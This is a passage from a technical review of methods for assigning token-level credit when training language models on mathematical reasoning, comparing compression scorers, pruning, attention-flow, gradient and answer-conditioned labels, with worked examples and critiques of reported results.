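Accuracy barely fell, but this is a weak test of whether the scorer recognises important mathematics. GPT-3.5 still wrote its own reasoning in full, and the examples may mainly have shown it how to set out a solution. One of the examples printed in the paper calculates the profit on highlighter pens as $115 instead of the correct $95. If a prompt works despite such an error, the test would probably fail to detect a good deal of damage to the arithmetic.

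The compressed examples contain such damage. In a problem about counting fruit, compression shortened a sum of six ones to "1 + 1 = 6". The deleted symbols look repetitive, like a speaker's repeated "thank you" in a transcript, but the equation is false without them.

Pan and colleagues suggest that different kinds of text share similar patterns of redundancy. As evidence, they report that adding 50,000 trivia examples to the training data raised the average score on a set of long-document tasks only from 39.1 to 39.5. Their suggestion is plausible for ordinary prose, since "the" is as dispensable in a proof as in council minutes, but this result gives little evidence that it holds for equations.

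### Selective Context and the problem with surprisal

*Compressing Context to Enhance Inference Efficiency of Large Language Models* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes Selective Context, an older compression method that needs no labels. The method uses an ordinary left-to-right language model to compute each token's surprisal. It then adds up the surprisals within each phrase and deletes the phrases whose totals fall below a chosen percentile, on the assumption that a model reading the shortened text can fill in the predictable parts.

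Li and colleagues tested this method on news articles, scientific papers and chats. When it deleted half the content, a model's replies were closer in meaning to its replies to the full text than when half was deleted at random (similarity scores of 0.900 and 0.873).

The results of calculations are often predictable too, so surprisal is a poor guide to which tokens matter in mathematical reasoning. In the invented trace, the first "68" has a surprisal of 0.11 nats, "So" has 0.51, "Wait" has 1.20 and the mistaken "58" has 2.30. Selective Context applied to single tokens would delete "68", the result of the sum, before "So" or "Wait". It would delete the mistaken "58" last of the four.

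Li and colleagues also noticed that surprisal tends to fall towards the end of a text, so they scored one sentence at a time. In a reasoning trace, this makes repeated results seem to add information. If the scorer processes "So the answer is 68" without the sum before it, for example, the repeated "68" gets a high surprisal.

### TokenSkip: training a model to write the short version

*TokenSkip* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the LLMLingua-2 scorer to shorten reasoning traces, then trains models on the shortened traces. A model first solves the training problems. The method discards traces with wrong answers, prunes each remaining trace to a randomly chosen fraction of its length, between 50% and 100%, and writes that fraction after the question. Fine-tuning teaches the model to produce a trace at the requested fraction of its full length. One shortened trace contains the passage "Deanna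 26 Marcus five younger 26 - 5 21", which is still easy to follow.

The table gives accuracy, with the average number of reasoning tokens in brackets. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems.

| Model and test | Original model | Asked for 70% | Asked for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 86.2% (213) | 82.5% (150) | 78.2% (113) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 48.6% (503) | 46.7% (349) | 40.2% (292) |
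| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 83.7% (315) | 80.1% (233) | 74.4% (171) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 91.4% (298) | 89.9% (217) | 86.0% (151) |
| Qwen2.5-14B, GSM8K | 93.1% (313) | 93.4% (219) | 91.4% (157) |

The Llama model scored 86.7% on GSM8K when asked for a full-length trace, so the losses there come from the compression, not the fine-tuning. On MATH-500, Xia and colleagues reduced the length limit along with the requested fraction, which cut off some answers. When they restored the original limit, the model beat its version before fine-tuning by 1.3 to 2.6 points at 70–90% of full length.

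Models trained on LLMLingua-2's deletions did better than models trained on Selective Context's, and models trained on GPT-4o's did better still. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that LLMLingua-2 was not specifically trained on mathematical text, and the GPT-4o result suggests that this made its deletions less effective.

### Agreement with human labels

The 100 samples that Liu and colleagues labelled by hand allow a more direct check of LLMLingua-2. Its precision was 0.80, meaning that people agreed with 80% of its "significant" labels. Its recall was 0.92, meaning that it found 92% of the tokens people marked as significant. The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.85.

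If people mark 500 tokens of a 1,000-token trace as significant, then at these rates the scorer labels about 575 tokens significant, including 461 of the 500. A length penalty would spare about 114 tokens that people consider filler and penalize 39 that they consider important.

Whether an F1 of 0.85 is good depends on what share of the tokens people marked as significant. A rule that labels every token significant would score 0.67 if people marked half of them. It would score 0.82 if they marked 70%, so the scorer would have added little in that case.

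The larger limitation is that the check measures agreement about which words look important. The annotators favoured numbers and formulas over linking words, and GPT-4 did much the same when it shortened the transcripts, so they were likely to agree. Neither set of labels was based on changing a token and seeing what happened to the answer. When Lin and colleagues did measure effects, the critical token was usually not the error that people had marked. The annotators' criteria would class "Wait" as filler, but in the invented trace it changes the chance of success more than any other token the model wrote.

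### Greedy pruning

A model's own probabilities can replace the outside scorer. *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (Singh and Hakkani-Tür, 2026) uses greedy pruning, which starts with a question, a complete trace and its correct answer. The method tries deleting each token in the trace and computes how probable the remaining text is under the model. It permanently removes the token whose deletion leaves the highest probability, then tests the remaining tokens again, until the trace reaches the target length. The order of removal ranks the tokens, with the most dispensable first.

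Singh and Hakkani-Tür use two versions of "how probable". If $R_K$ is the part of the trace that remains, the answer-only objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ANS}} = \log P(A \mid Q, R_K)$$

and the joint objective, which they use by default, also counts the probability of the reasoning:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{JOINT}} = \log P(R_K \mid Q) + \log P(A \mid Q, R_K)$$

Retesting matters because a token's importance depends on which other tokens remain. In the invented trace, either copy of "68" may be dispensable while the other is there, but deleting one makes the other more important. Singh and Hakkani-Tür found that rankings from the full trace predicted later removals less well than rankings they recomputed as they removed tokens.

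The joint objective has a side effect that is easy to miss. Deleting a token also removes that token's own log-probability from the total, so the objective changes by

$$\text{surprisal of the token} \;-\; \text{loss of log-probability in the text after it}$$

Deleting "Wait" gains 1.20 nats before counting any harm to the later text, while deleting the first "68" gains only 0.11. The joint objective thus favours removing surprising tokens, whereas Selective Context removes predictable ones. A correctly calculated number can remain partly because it is easy for the model to predict.

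Singh and Hakkani-Tür had stronger models write correct traces, pruned the same traces with different methods, and trained weaker models on the results. When the pruned traces were matched in length, greedy pruning produced the most accurate weaker models on GSM8K, MATH and MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions from many subjects. It beat pruning by TokenSkip's scorer, pruning by surprisal, and uniform pruning, which deletes tokens at random. Surprisal and uniform pruning did especially badly on GSM8K when they removed a large share of the tokens.

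Every pruning method, including random deletion, produced better students than no training. Student accuracy therefore also reflects how well students can learn from the text, and they may learn more easily from text to which the stronger model assigns a high probability. The answer-only objective produced weaker students than the joint one, although it measures the connection with the answer more directly.

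### What survives and what goes first

Singh and Hakkani-Tür had another language model sort the tokens of 1,000 GSM8K traces into six categories, then tracked how quickly each category disappeared.

| Method | Tends to keep | Tends to remove early |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy pruning, joint objective | Numbers, symbols and equations | Pronouns and other references, such as "she" and "this" |
| TokenSkip's scorer | Symbols, names and verbal mathematics, to a similar degree | References and grammatical words |
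| Surprisal | Narration and verbal mathematics, such as "half" and "total" | Symbols and other predictable tokens |

Greedy pruning separated the categories most clearly. Under the answer-only objective, symbols were still kept longer than references, but both were closer to the rate expected from random deletion. Part of the strong preference for symbols therefore comes from the probability of the reasoning text, as the formula for the joint objective would suggest.

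This precision takes a lot of compute. Cutting a 250-token trace to 70% of its length requires about 16,000 evaluations of the text. Pruning 8,000 traces took 20 hours on eight Nvidia H100 processors, or 72 seconds of processor time per trace. A trace ten times as long needs 100 times as many evaluations, each with at least ten times as much computation, so it would take at least 20 hours of processor time. Singh and Hakkani-Tür trained a small network to predict the deletion scores from attention weights instead. After training on 200 examples, its predictions correlated at 0.88 with the true scores, so an approximation that uses less compute looks feasible.

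### Deletable is not the same as unneeded

A token may still have been needed even if deleting it from the finished trace does no harm. Singh and Hakkani-Tür describe their ranks as the sensitivity of the model's probabilities to deletion, and caution that the ranks are "not intended as faithful or causal explanations of a model's internal computation". But they also write that pruning reveals which parts of the reasoning are functionally necessary for correct answers, which is a stronger claim than their method supports.

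The inference fails because all the later text stays in place, as with masking. Suppose that a planning sentence raises the chance of finding the right equation from 20% to 80%, and that the equation leads to the right answer 95% of the time. Deleting the plan after the equation has been written may change nothing. But if the model had never written the plan, its chance of success would have been 19% instead of 76%. The decision to convert the hexadecimal number in the *Thought Anchors* problem is a real example.

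Words with little content raise the same difficulty. Writing "So" gives the model another pass through its network, and later tokens can use the results of that pass. Those results may already have shaped the rest of the trace before the word is deleted. Greedy pruning has also been applied only to correct traces of up to about 500 tokens, so it provides no evidence about the false starts and corrections in longer ones.

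Removing tokens during generation comes closer to testing whether they are needed. *Think Clearly* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) interrupts a reasoning model every 200 tokens with an instruction to stop and summarise. It measures how much attention the end-of-thinking marker gives to each earlier token, then removes the least-attended tokens from the model's cache, starting with those in the least-attended reasoning steps. The model then resumes reasoning. With a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on AMC 2023 rose from 75.0% to 82.5%, and average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 57.9% to 63.4%.

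These gains suggest that old tokens can become a distraction, but the model had already used them to produce later ones. Singh and Hakkani-Tür also point out that removing a token from the cache leaves its influence in the stored states of the tokens after it. Writing a false start could help the model by ruling out an approach, even if removing it afterwards also helps.

Training a model to write without the tokens is a better test, and its results depend on the model. With TokenSkip, Qwen2.5-14B used about 40% fewer tokens on GSM8K and lost only 0.4 points of accuracy, so it evidently did not need most of the tokens it left out. At the same requested compression, Qwen2.5-3B lost 6.4 points. In the greedy-pruning experiments, the students became steadily more accurate as their training traces kept more tokens, which suggests that the deleted tokens were not useless.

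## Labels the model produces once the answer is known

After a rollout ends, the training software can run the model over the finished text again and use the model's internal signals to label the tokens. Some methods need only the answer the model gave, right or wrong, while others put the correct answer in the prompt. In most methods, the checker has already set the rollout's reward, and the labels determine each token's share.

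### Attention from later tokens

Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, measured how much attention each token receives from the tokens after it. They took the 30% of attention heads (each head has its own set of weights) that look furthest back on average, and scored token $s$ by the average attention it gets from tokens 10 to 100 positions later:

$$\text{FAI}_s = \text{average of } a_{t,s} \text{ over } t = s+10, \dots, s+100$$

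They call tokens with high scores anchors. They also used the 30% of attention heads with the shortest reach to measure how far back the model attends at each position. This distance tends to jump at the start of a new phrase. They call the tokens at these jumps preplan tokens, because the model seems to draw on earlier text there before it starts the next idea. The "preplan-and-anchor rhythm" is only a tendency. An anchor coincided with or followed such a jump 53% of the time, compared with 37% if the jumps had fallen at random.

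In training, the top 40% of tokens by this score received 1.5 times the usual credit. The best version, coupled credit, moves part of an anchor's bonus to the preplan token before it when the anchor was almost fully predictable.

Direct attention misses tokens that affect the answer through other tokens. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, therefore traced whole paths from the question to the answer. Let $W_{ik}$ be the attention that token $k$ pays to the earlier token $i$. Working backwards from the answer, where the reach $h$ is 1, they computed how strongly each token connects to it, then rescaled the links:

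$$h(i) = \sum_{k>i} W_{ik}\,h(k), \qquad W'_{ik} = \frac{W_{ik}\,h(k)}{h(i)}$$

FlowTracer sends one unit of flow from the question along the attention links between tokens, and gives 1.5 times the credit to the 40% of tokens that carry the most flow. Each link's share of the flow depends on its attention weight multiplied by the reach of the token it leads to. For example, if a token receives attention of 0.5 from a token with reach 0.8, and 0.4 from a token with reach 0.1, the products are 0.40 and 0.04, so 91% of the flow takes the first link and 9% takes the second. The attention weights alone would have split it 56% to 44%.

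Both methods need one extra pass over the finished text. Fast attention software does not store the attention weights, so Li, Dong and colleagues ran a separate copy of the model to obtain them. Dong and colleagues measured an overhead of 2.1–4.5% of training time. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with responses limited to about 1,000 or 8,000 tokens.

| Tokens that get extra credit | Qwen3-4B, 1,000 (%) | Qwen3-8B, 1,000 (%) | Qwen3-4B, 8,000 (%) |
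|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 37.1 | 39.4 | 44.8 |
| Random | 37.1 | 39.6 | 44.7 |
| High entropy | 37.2 | 40.1 | 44.5 |
| Anchors and preplan tokens (coupled) | 39.2 | 43.2 | 47.3 |
| High flow (FlowTracer) | 39.4 | 43.4 | 48.6 |

The gains over random credit are fairly large for this field, but tracing whole paths added only 0.2 points to the coupled scheme's score on short responses. Dong and colleagues make the difference look larger by comparing FlowTracer with a simpler attention baseline, which averaged 38.6%, 41.3% and 47.2%.

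They also tested whether high-flow tokens matter by blocking attention to 20% of the tokens and regenerating. The answer changed in 45.9% of cases when they blocked high-flow tokens, 29.5% for random tokens and 14.9% for low-flow ones. This result was likely in advance, because flow measures attention paths to the answer and blocking cuts those paths. Li, Dong and colleagues ran a more independent test. They forced a different token at one position and let the model continue. The new text shared fewer content words with the original when the position was an anchor (an overlap of 0.53) than when it was a low-scoring position (0.63). This shows that the text changed, but it doesn't show whether its chance of being right changed.

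The method's chief weakness is that the high-flow tokens it credits are often punctuation, line breaks and repeated symbols. When Dong and colleagues gave extra credit only to high-flow punctuation and other delimiters, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 38.8%, achieving about three-quarters of the full gain. Crediting only high-flow content words gave 37.6%. A comma can matter a great deal inside the model, which may gather information from a whole clause at that position. But the update makes the model more likely to write a comma there, and whether to write one was rarely the important decision. The results also seem sensitive to the choice of the top 40% of tokens. With the top 20% or 60% instead, the 8-billion-parameter model's average fell from 43.4% to about 40%.

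### Perturbation and gradients

Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, label tokens by how much the model's final answer depends on them. Their more exact version, OAR-P, works like the span masking described earlier, but on single tokens. It replaces token $t$ with a padding token and compares the model's probabilities for the answer before and after:

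$$I_t = D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{final}} \,\|\, P^{(t)}_{\text{final}}\big)$$

A response of 1,000 tokens needs 1,000 extra passes. Each update takes 18.7 times as long as GRPO's if the passes run one after another, and 4.2 times as long if they run in batches. These figures exclude the time spent generating responses, which here had at most 1,024 tokens.

The faster version, OAR-G, estimates all the scores together from a gradient. The divergence above is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is also zero. OAR-G therefore adds a little random noise to every token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model) and takes the gradient of the resulting divergence. Each update takes 1.4 times as long as GRPO's. The scores depend partly on the noise, so a second draw could rank the tokens differently.

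On Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO averaged 51.3%, random weights 51.1%, entropy weights 52.5%, OAR-G 53.2% and OAR-P 53.7%. These averages combine accuracy on one attempt with the share of problems solved in 32 attempts. To check the labels, Li, Kang and colleagues replaced tokens in 500 correct responses with the model's second choice and let the model continue from there. Both versions of OAR identified more of the tokens whose replacement made the answer wrong than entropy did.

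*GRAIL* (Pala, Toh and Poria, 2026) removes the noise by taking the gradient of the answer's log-probability, which is not usually zero. It multiplies that gradient elementwise by each token's embedding and uses the size of the result as the token's score. This takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas OAR-G needs two forward passes and one backward. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

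| Method | Qwen3-4B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.2 | 57.7 |
| OAR-G | 57.4 | 55.8 |
| GRAIL, all rollouts | 58.2 | 58.8 |
| GRAIL, correct rollouts only | 53.3 | 58.2 |
| GRAIL, wrong rollouts only | 58.9 | 62.0 |

OAR-G did worse than GRPO on the larger model, although a competing group ran that test and may have tuned OAR-G less carefully than its inventors would have. The gains that Pala and colleagues highlight for these two models come from the last row, which they picked from three options using the benchmark scores themselves. Picking this way tends to inflate the result. With all rollouts weighted, the larger model gained only about one point.

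GRAIL's scores also depend on position. They peak in the first and last tenths of the reasoning, apparently regardless of content, because every later token can attend to the opening and the final lines are next to the answer. Between those peaks, wrong rollouts have higher scores than correct ones. Pala and colleagues suggest that the scores are concentrated around the mistakes, but they did not compare the scores with where the reasoning failed.

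### A first-order estimate from someone else's judgement

Gradients can also divide up a score that comes from another model. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, start from a process reward model. They want to know how far its score for a step, $R$, would fall if padding replaced a token. Instead of running the reward model once per token, they multiply the gradient by the distance between the two embeddings:

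$$I_i \approx \nabla_{e_i} R \cdot (e_i - e_{\text{pad}})$$

One forward and one backward pass through the reward model are enough to compute $I_i$ for every token. Each token's reward is its step's score plus a bonus proportional to the size of $I_i$.

The estimate assumes that the score changes at a constant rate as padding replaces the token. Suppose the score is a logistic function of an internal total, which is 5 with the token and would be −1 without it. Removing the token would lower the score from 0.99 to 0.27, a loss of 0.72. But the curve is almost flat at 5, so the estimate is only 0.04. An important token can therefore look unimportant when the reward model's score is already close to 0 or 1.

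On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO averaged 48.0% over seven mathematics benchmarks. Adding the step scores raised the average to 50.6%, and dividing those scores among tokens raised it to 53.8%. The fair baseline for token labels is 50.6%, because GRPO alone did not use the reward model. The choice of reward model mattered more than dividing the scores, with results ranging from 50.0% to 53.8% across the three models Wu and colleagues tried.

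Wu and colleagues also found that ignoring the sign of $I_i$ worked better than using it (53.8% against 52.6%). Without the sign, a token that lowered the score of a well-scored step earns the same kind of bonus as one that raised it. They suggest that the positive and negative terms are out of balance within a step. Another possibility is that the estimated signs are too unreliable to use.

### Probability with and without the correct answer

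Another family of methods compares each generated token's probability with and without the correct answer $y^*$ in the prompt $x$.

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y^*, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_t$ is the token and $y_{<t}$ is everything written before it. A ratio above 1 means the model assigns the token a higher probability when given the answer. The idea comes from self-distillation, in which a copy of the model given the answer serves as teacher for a copy without it.

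Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *OPPO*, treat the ratio as evidence about whether the rollout will succeed. Let $V_t$ be the belief in success before token $t$. Bayes' rule updates the odds of success by comparing how often the token appears in successes and in failures:

$$\frac{V_{t+1}}{1-V_{t+1}} = \frac{V_t}{1-V_t} \times \frac{P(y_t \mid \text{success})}{P(y_t \mid \text{failure})}$$

Neither probability can be observed directly, so OPPO replaces the first with the model's probability when the prompt includes the answer, and the second with the model's ordinary probability. The last fraction then becomes $\lambda_t$. A token's credit is the change in belief, $V_{t+1} - V_t$.

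Suppose three of eight rollouts for a problem were correct. OPPO adds one imaginary success and one failure to these counts, so its starting estimate of the chance of success is 4/10 = 0.40, or odds of 2 to 3. The model then writes two tokens.

| | Probability without the answer | Probability with the answer | Ratio | Odds of success | Belief | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 0.67 | 0.40 | |
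| First token | 0.30 | 0.60 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.57 | +0.17 |
| Second token | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.07 |

The credits add up to the total change in belief, +0.10. The same evidence changes the belief less once the outcome looks settled. A ratio of 2 raises a belief of 0.50 by 0.17, but raises a belief of 0.95 by only 0.02. Plain self-distillation would treat a token with that ratio the same way in both cases.

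OPPO's second substitution makes the credits too small. If the probability with the answer equalled the probability among successes, Bayes' rule would give the new belief as $\lambda_t V_t$. The two beliefs would be 0.80 and 0.60, and the credits +0.40 and −0.20, more than twice OPPO's. Li, Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the error is largest when belief is near one half, where the method assigns most of its credit. This substitution also makes OPPO's estimate fall slightly with each token, averaged over the tokens that the model might write next, although the true chance of success stays constant on average. However, it keeps the estimate between 0 and 1, which $\lambda_t V_t$ would not do with imperfect probabilities.

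Scoring with the trained model added 35% to the time per step, and scoring with a 32-billion-parameter model added 95%. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B. SDPO is a self-distillation method that uses the ratio without tracking belief.

| Method | MATH-500 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8 | 46.4 |
| SDPO | 74.6 | 48.2 |
| OPPO, scored by the trained model | 76.0 | 49.5 |
| OPPO, scored by the 32-billion-parameter model | 77.4 | 51.3 |
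| OPPO without sign anchoring | 71.8 | 43.0 |

The AIME figures warrant some caution because an appendix reports different scores for what appears to be the same comparison, 26.7% for GRPO and 31.7% for OPPO. The gain is similar, but the two sets of scores can't both describe the same runs.

The last row shows OPPO without a safeguard on the sign of each credit. OPPO normally keeps only the size of each credit and takes the sign from the checker, so every token in a correct rollout starts with positive credit and every token in a wrong one with negative credit. A later normalisation across the group can still flip small credits. Without the checker's sign, tokens in wrong rollouts earned positive credit whenever they fitted the correct answer. Training reward rose fastest at first, then collapsed after about 150 steps.

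Piao and Park (2026), in *GeneralThinker*, found much the same with a training method that doesn't need a program to check answers. They reward each rollout by the probability of the correct answer after its reasoning, then adjust each token's share using the token's probability when the answer is in the prompt. This takes two extra passes per response. Without limits on the adjustment, average accuracy on general-knowledge benchmarks fell from 36.4% to 34.3%. When they clipped extreme values and kept the adjustment from reversing the sign of a token's credit, accuracy rose to 37.0%. Only about 1% of tokens would have changed sign, so a few badly wrong labels seem to cause most of the drop in accuracy. On mathematics and science, the full method gained 2.5 points, but more than half of that came from one test, AMC 2023, where the model solved 30% of the problems instead of 20%.

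### Asking for a judgement in words

A language model can also be asked which parts of a solution were wrong. Wu and colleagues describe one such method, CAPO, which has an existing language model identify the incorrect steps and then penalizes every token in them. This avoids training a reward model, but the existing model has to write out its assessment, which is far slower than a single pass over finished text.

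People can read a written verdict and dispute it, which they can't do with an attention weight. But the verdict applies to whole steps, so it penalizes tokens that copied a number correctly along with the token that gave the wrong sum. Finding errors is also a different task from assigning credit, since the critical tokens that Lin and colleagues found by sampling were usually not the errors that people had marked.

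### When the model misjudges its own reasoning

All of these labels are partly circular when the model being trained produces them. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that 1 is a prime number and counts it as one in a solution. With the correct answer in the prompt, it may still assign that step a high probability, because it does not connect the step with the wrong answer. The ratio then stays near 1, and the label does not mark the step as a mistake. Attention and gradients have the same weakness, because they show what the model relied on to reach its answer, whether or not that reliance was justified.

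SPRO, another method that Wu and colleagues describe, is even more circular. It rewards a token according to how much more likely it is under the trained model than under a reference model, which risks reinforcing whatever training has already changed. Even so, SPRO averaged 38.4% on six mathematics and coding benchmarks in their tests, compared with 33.5% for GRPO.

One reply is that the checker still decides whether a rollout counts as right or wrong, so bad labels can misdirect credit within a rollout but can't cause a wrong answer to be rewarded. I find this convincing as far as stability goes, and the OPPO experiments support it. But the safeguard defeats much of the purpose of token credit. Suppose the small model from the earlier example writes "68", starts checking, and changes its answer to "58". Given the correct answer, "68" looks more likely, so its raw credit is positive. Sign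 anchoring turns this credit into a penalty of the same size, so tokens that helped more are penalized more.

Credit is also defined relative to the model being trained, so a stronger model's labels aren't necessarily better. In the OPPO experiments, self-labelling seemed to lower accuracy only slightly. AIME accuracy was 49.5% when the 4-billion-parameter model scored itself, and 50.2%, 50.8% and 51.3% with scorers of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Part of that gain may be knowledge passing from the larger model to the smaller one.

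### Tokens that give the answer away

Labels that use the correct answer have a further problem, because a model that has been shown the answer can state it without working it out. Suppose the small model opens with "68" and no working one time in a thousand. It solves the problem 80% of the time, so among its successes this opening has a probability of 0.001 / 0.8 = 0.00125, and the true ratio is 0.00125 / 0.001 = 1.25. With "The answer is 68" in the prompt, the same opening might have a probability of 0.2. The ratio is then 0.2 / 0.001 = 200, and the method gives most of the credit to a guess.

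The true ratio is the chance of success after the token divided by the chance before it, $V_t$, so it cannot exceed $1/V_t$. This bound can be used to check estimated ratios. If the chance of success before the token is 80%, any ratio above 1.25 must reflect something other than a change in that chance. OPPO limits the ratio to about 20, which is too high to exclude many such errors.

*DemoPSD* (2026) finds the distortion mainly at numerical answers and steps that reveal the solution. The distortion can also suppress useful behaviour. According to *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, a teacher that has been given the answer stops hesitating. It would then assign a low probability to words like "Wait", even on problems where the student needs to check its work. The review ranks the bare final answer, which OPPO and GeneralThinker use, as the riskiest hint. A worked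 solution gives away just as much, but it also supplies reasoning that leads to the answer.

The problem is worst when the student has to copy the teacher's probabilities. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) argues that this goal is ill-posed, because the teacher's choices depend on information that the student lacks. At best, the student can match an average over the answers that seem possible. Its remedy, RLSD, uses the teacher only to set the size of each token's update, as OPPO does. *DemoPSD* says RLSD avoids leakage entirely. That seems too strong, since a correct rollout that states its answer too early could still earn its largest reward for doing so.

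Other remedies restrict where the hint applies. *H$^2$SD* (2026) lists several, including one that weights the signal by the model's confidence and another, SRPO, that uses self-distillation only for failed rollouts and ordinary GRPO for successful ones. Under SRPO, the premature guess in the example above would no longer receive hindsight credit, because it was correct. But the teacher still influences failed rollouts, where the answer may pull the student towards a result it had no way of deriving. *PreSO* (2026) tries to separate the teacher's changes into reasoning a student could in principle recover unaided and shortcuts that depend on the known answer. Piao and Park concede that their signal may follow "answer-revealing cues", and propose applying it only at high-entropy tokens. In the invented trace, "68" falls below the 80/20 study's cutoff, so this restriction would protect it but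 also deny it any extra credit.

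## Using the labels to weight the update

Most methods use a label by multiplying the rollout's advantage by a token weight:

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = w_{i,t}\,A_i$$

Here $A_i$ is the advantage GRPO assigns to rollout $i$ as a whole, and $w_{i,t}$ is the weight of its token $t$. Uniform credit sets every weight to 1. The training software treats the weights as constants, so training cannot raise the model's score by changing them.

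### From a label to a weight

The simplest weight is a hard mask, which is 1 for selected tokens and 0 for the rest. The 80/20 study used one. A mask requires only a ranking of the tokens, but it ignores a token just below the cutoff and fully counts a nearly identical one just above it. Continuous weights avoid this jump.

In *DelTA*, Zhang, Wu and Lin (2026) tested both selecting tokens and weighting them on Qwen3-8B. They scored each token by how typical its gradient is of right or wrong responses. Training on only the top-scoring half of the tokens beat training on all of them. A random half did about as well as all of them, and the bottom half made training collapse. With continuous weights between 0.8 and 1.2, average accuracy on four competition benchmarks was 23.3%, compared with 19.1% for DAPO. Replacing the continuous weights reduced accuracy to 20.9% when every weight was either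 0.8 or 1.2, and to 20.8% when the weights were the raw scores, which run from 0 to 1.

Many methods also limit how much a noisy label can change the credit. *DeltaTTG* (2026) trains agents that take many actions, and weights each action by how much it reduces the predicted remaining work. It mixes in 20% uniform weight and caps each token's weight at five times the average.

Weights can also change during training. *Not only where, But when* (2026) points out that most methods choose which tokens to train on and assume that the model can learn from all of them at once. A schedule for the weights can depend on the step count, as in the anchor and explorer experiments, or on a measurement such as the model's entropy.

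The last choice is whether to weight tokens by the same rule in right and wrong answers, as HAPO does, or to reverse the weighting when the advantage is negative, as EAPO does.

### Keeping the mean and the sign

*Enhancing Multimodal RLVR with Pairwise Token Contrast and Adaptive Trajectory Confidence* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) states two conditions for redistributing credit without changing the checker's verdict. Every weight must be positive, so no token's credit changes sign, and the weights in each response must average 1, so the mean advantage stays the same.

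*Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* describes MCPO, a method that satisfies both. It converts the top-two margin into a score $h$, which is 0 for margins of 0.9 or more, 1 for margins of 0.3 or less, and linear in between. The raw weight is $4^{h}$ if the advantage is positive and $4^{-h}$ if it is negative. The final weight is the raw weight divided by the response's average raw weight. The table shows a response with three tokens.

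| Margin | Score | Raw weight, positive advantage | Final weight | Raw weight, negative advantage | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0 | 1 | 0.43 | 1 | 1.71 |
| 0.60 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.86 | 0.5 | 0.86 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 4 | 1.71 | 0.25 | 0.43 |

When the advantage is negative, the raw weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Dividing them by their average, 0.583, gives 1.71, 0.86 and 0.43. The penalty on the token the model was most certain of is therefore four times the penalty on the one it was least certain of.

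MCPO's weights keep the mean advantage the same but change the size of the update, because uncertain tokens have larger gradients. Suppose each position in the table had two possible tokens and the model wrote the likelier one, with probabilities 0.99, 0.80 and 0.60. Under uniform credit, the sizes of the gradients on those tokens' raw scores add up to 0.01 + 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.61. With MCPO's weights, they add up to 0.86 for a positive advantage and 0.36 for a negative one. In this example, the method therefore strengthens rewards and weakens penalties by about 41% each, as well as moving credit between tokens.

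MCPO raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 29.4% to 36.0% with a 2-billion-parameter model, and it beat GRPO on all five random selections of training problems. With Qwen3-4B, it raised accuracy from 23.0% to 27.8% over three selections. Answers also became two to three times longer, and across all runs accuracy rose and fell closely with answer length. The two largest gains came in runs where GRPO's answers averaged only 652 and 831 tokens. Much of the improvement may therefore come from avoiding very short answers, and the experiments cannot separate this effect from better credit assignment.

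Normalising can also turn meaningless differences between scores into large differences in weight. *ARCA* (Lafuente-Mercado, 2026) describes this problem for LoRA, which trains a small add-on while the original model stays fixed. Suppose three tokens have scores of 0.0001, 0.0001 and 0.0004. Dividing by their average gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 2, even if the differences are rounding noise. Adding 0.01 to each score before normalising gives weights of 0.99, 0.99 and 1.02, so the tokens receive nearly equal credit.

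Lafuente-Mercado suggests checking how concentrated the weights are. If the weights in a response of $T$ tokens are rescaled to add up to 1, the effective-token ratio is

$$\frac{1}{T\sum_t w_t^2}$$

It is 1 for uniform weights and $1/T$ if one token gets all the weight. For the three tokens in the margin example, it is 0.78. Lafuente-Mercado also argues that, under LoRA, entropy and surprisal mostly reflect the original model's uncertainty rather than what the adapter has learned. MCPO's gains came from LoRA training, so a label can apparently be useful even if it mostly reflects the original model.

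### When weighting biases learning

Whether a weight distorts learning depends on whether it is the same for every token the model could have written at that position. Let $\pi_k$ be the probability of token $k$, $A_k$ its average advantage and $w_k$ its weight. Averaged over the tokens the model might write, the push on the raw score of token $k$ is

$$\text{push}_k = \pi_k\Big(w_k A_k - \sum_a \pi_a w_a A_a\Big)$$

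If the prefix alone fixes the weight, every token at that position has the same $w$ and the push becomes

$$\text{push}_k = w\,\pi_k\Big(A_k - \sum_a \pi_a A_a\Big)$$

This is the ordinary update multiplied by $w$. The model learns faster or slower at that position but still shifts towards the better tokens. The weights can still affect the final model because all positions share the same parameters, and a larger weight gives a position more influence over them.

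The result is different if the weight depends on the token. Suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and both have an advantage of 1, so neither is better. If their weights are 0.5 and 1.5, the push on the common token is

$$0.9 \times 0.1 \times (0.5 - 1.5) = -0.09$$

The rare token gets a push of +0.09, so training makes the model write it more often, although it is no better than the other token. With equal weights, both pushes are zero.

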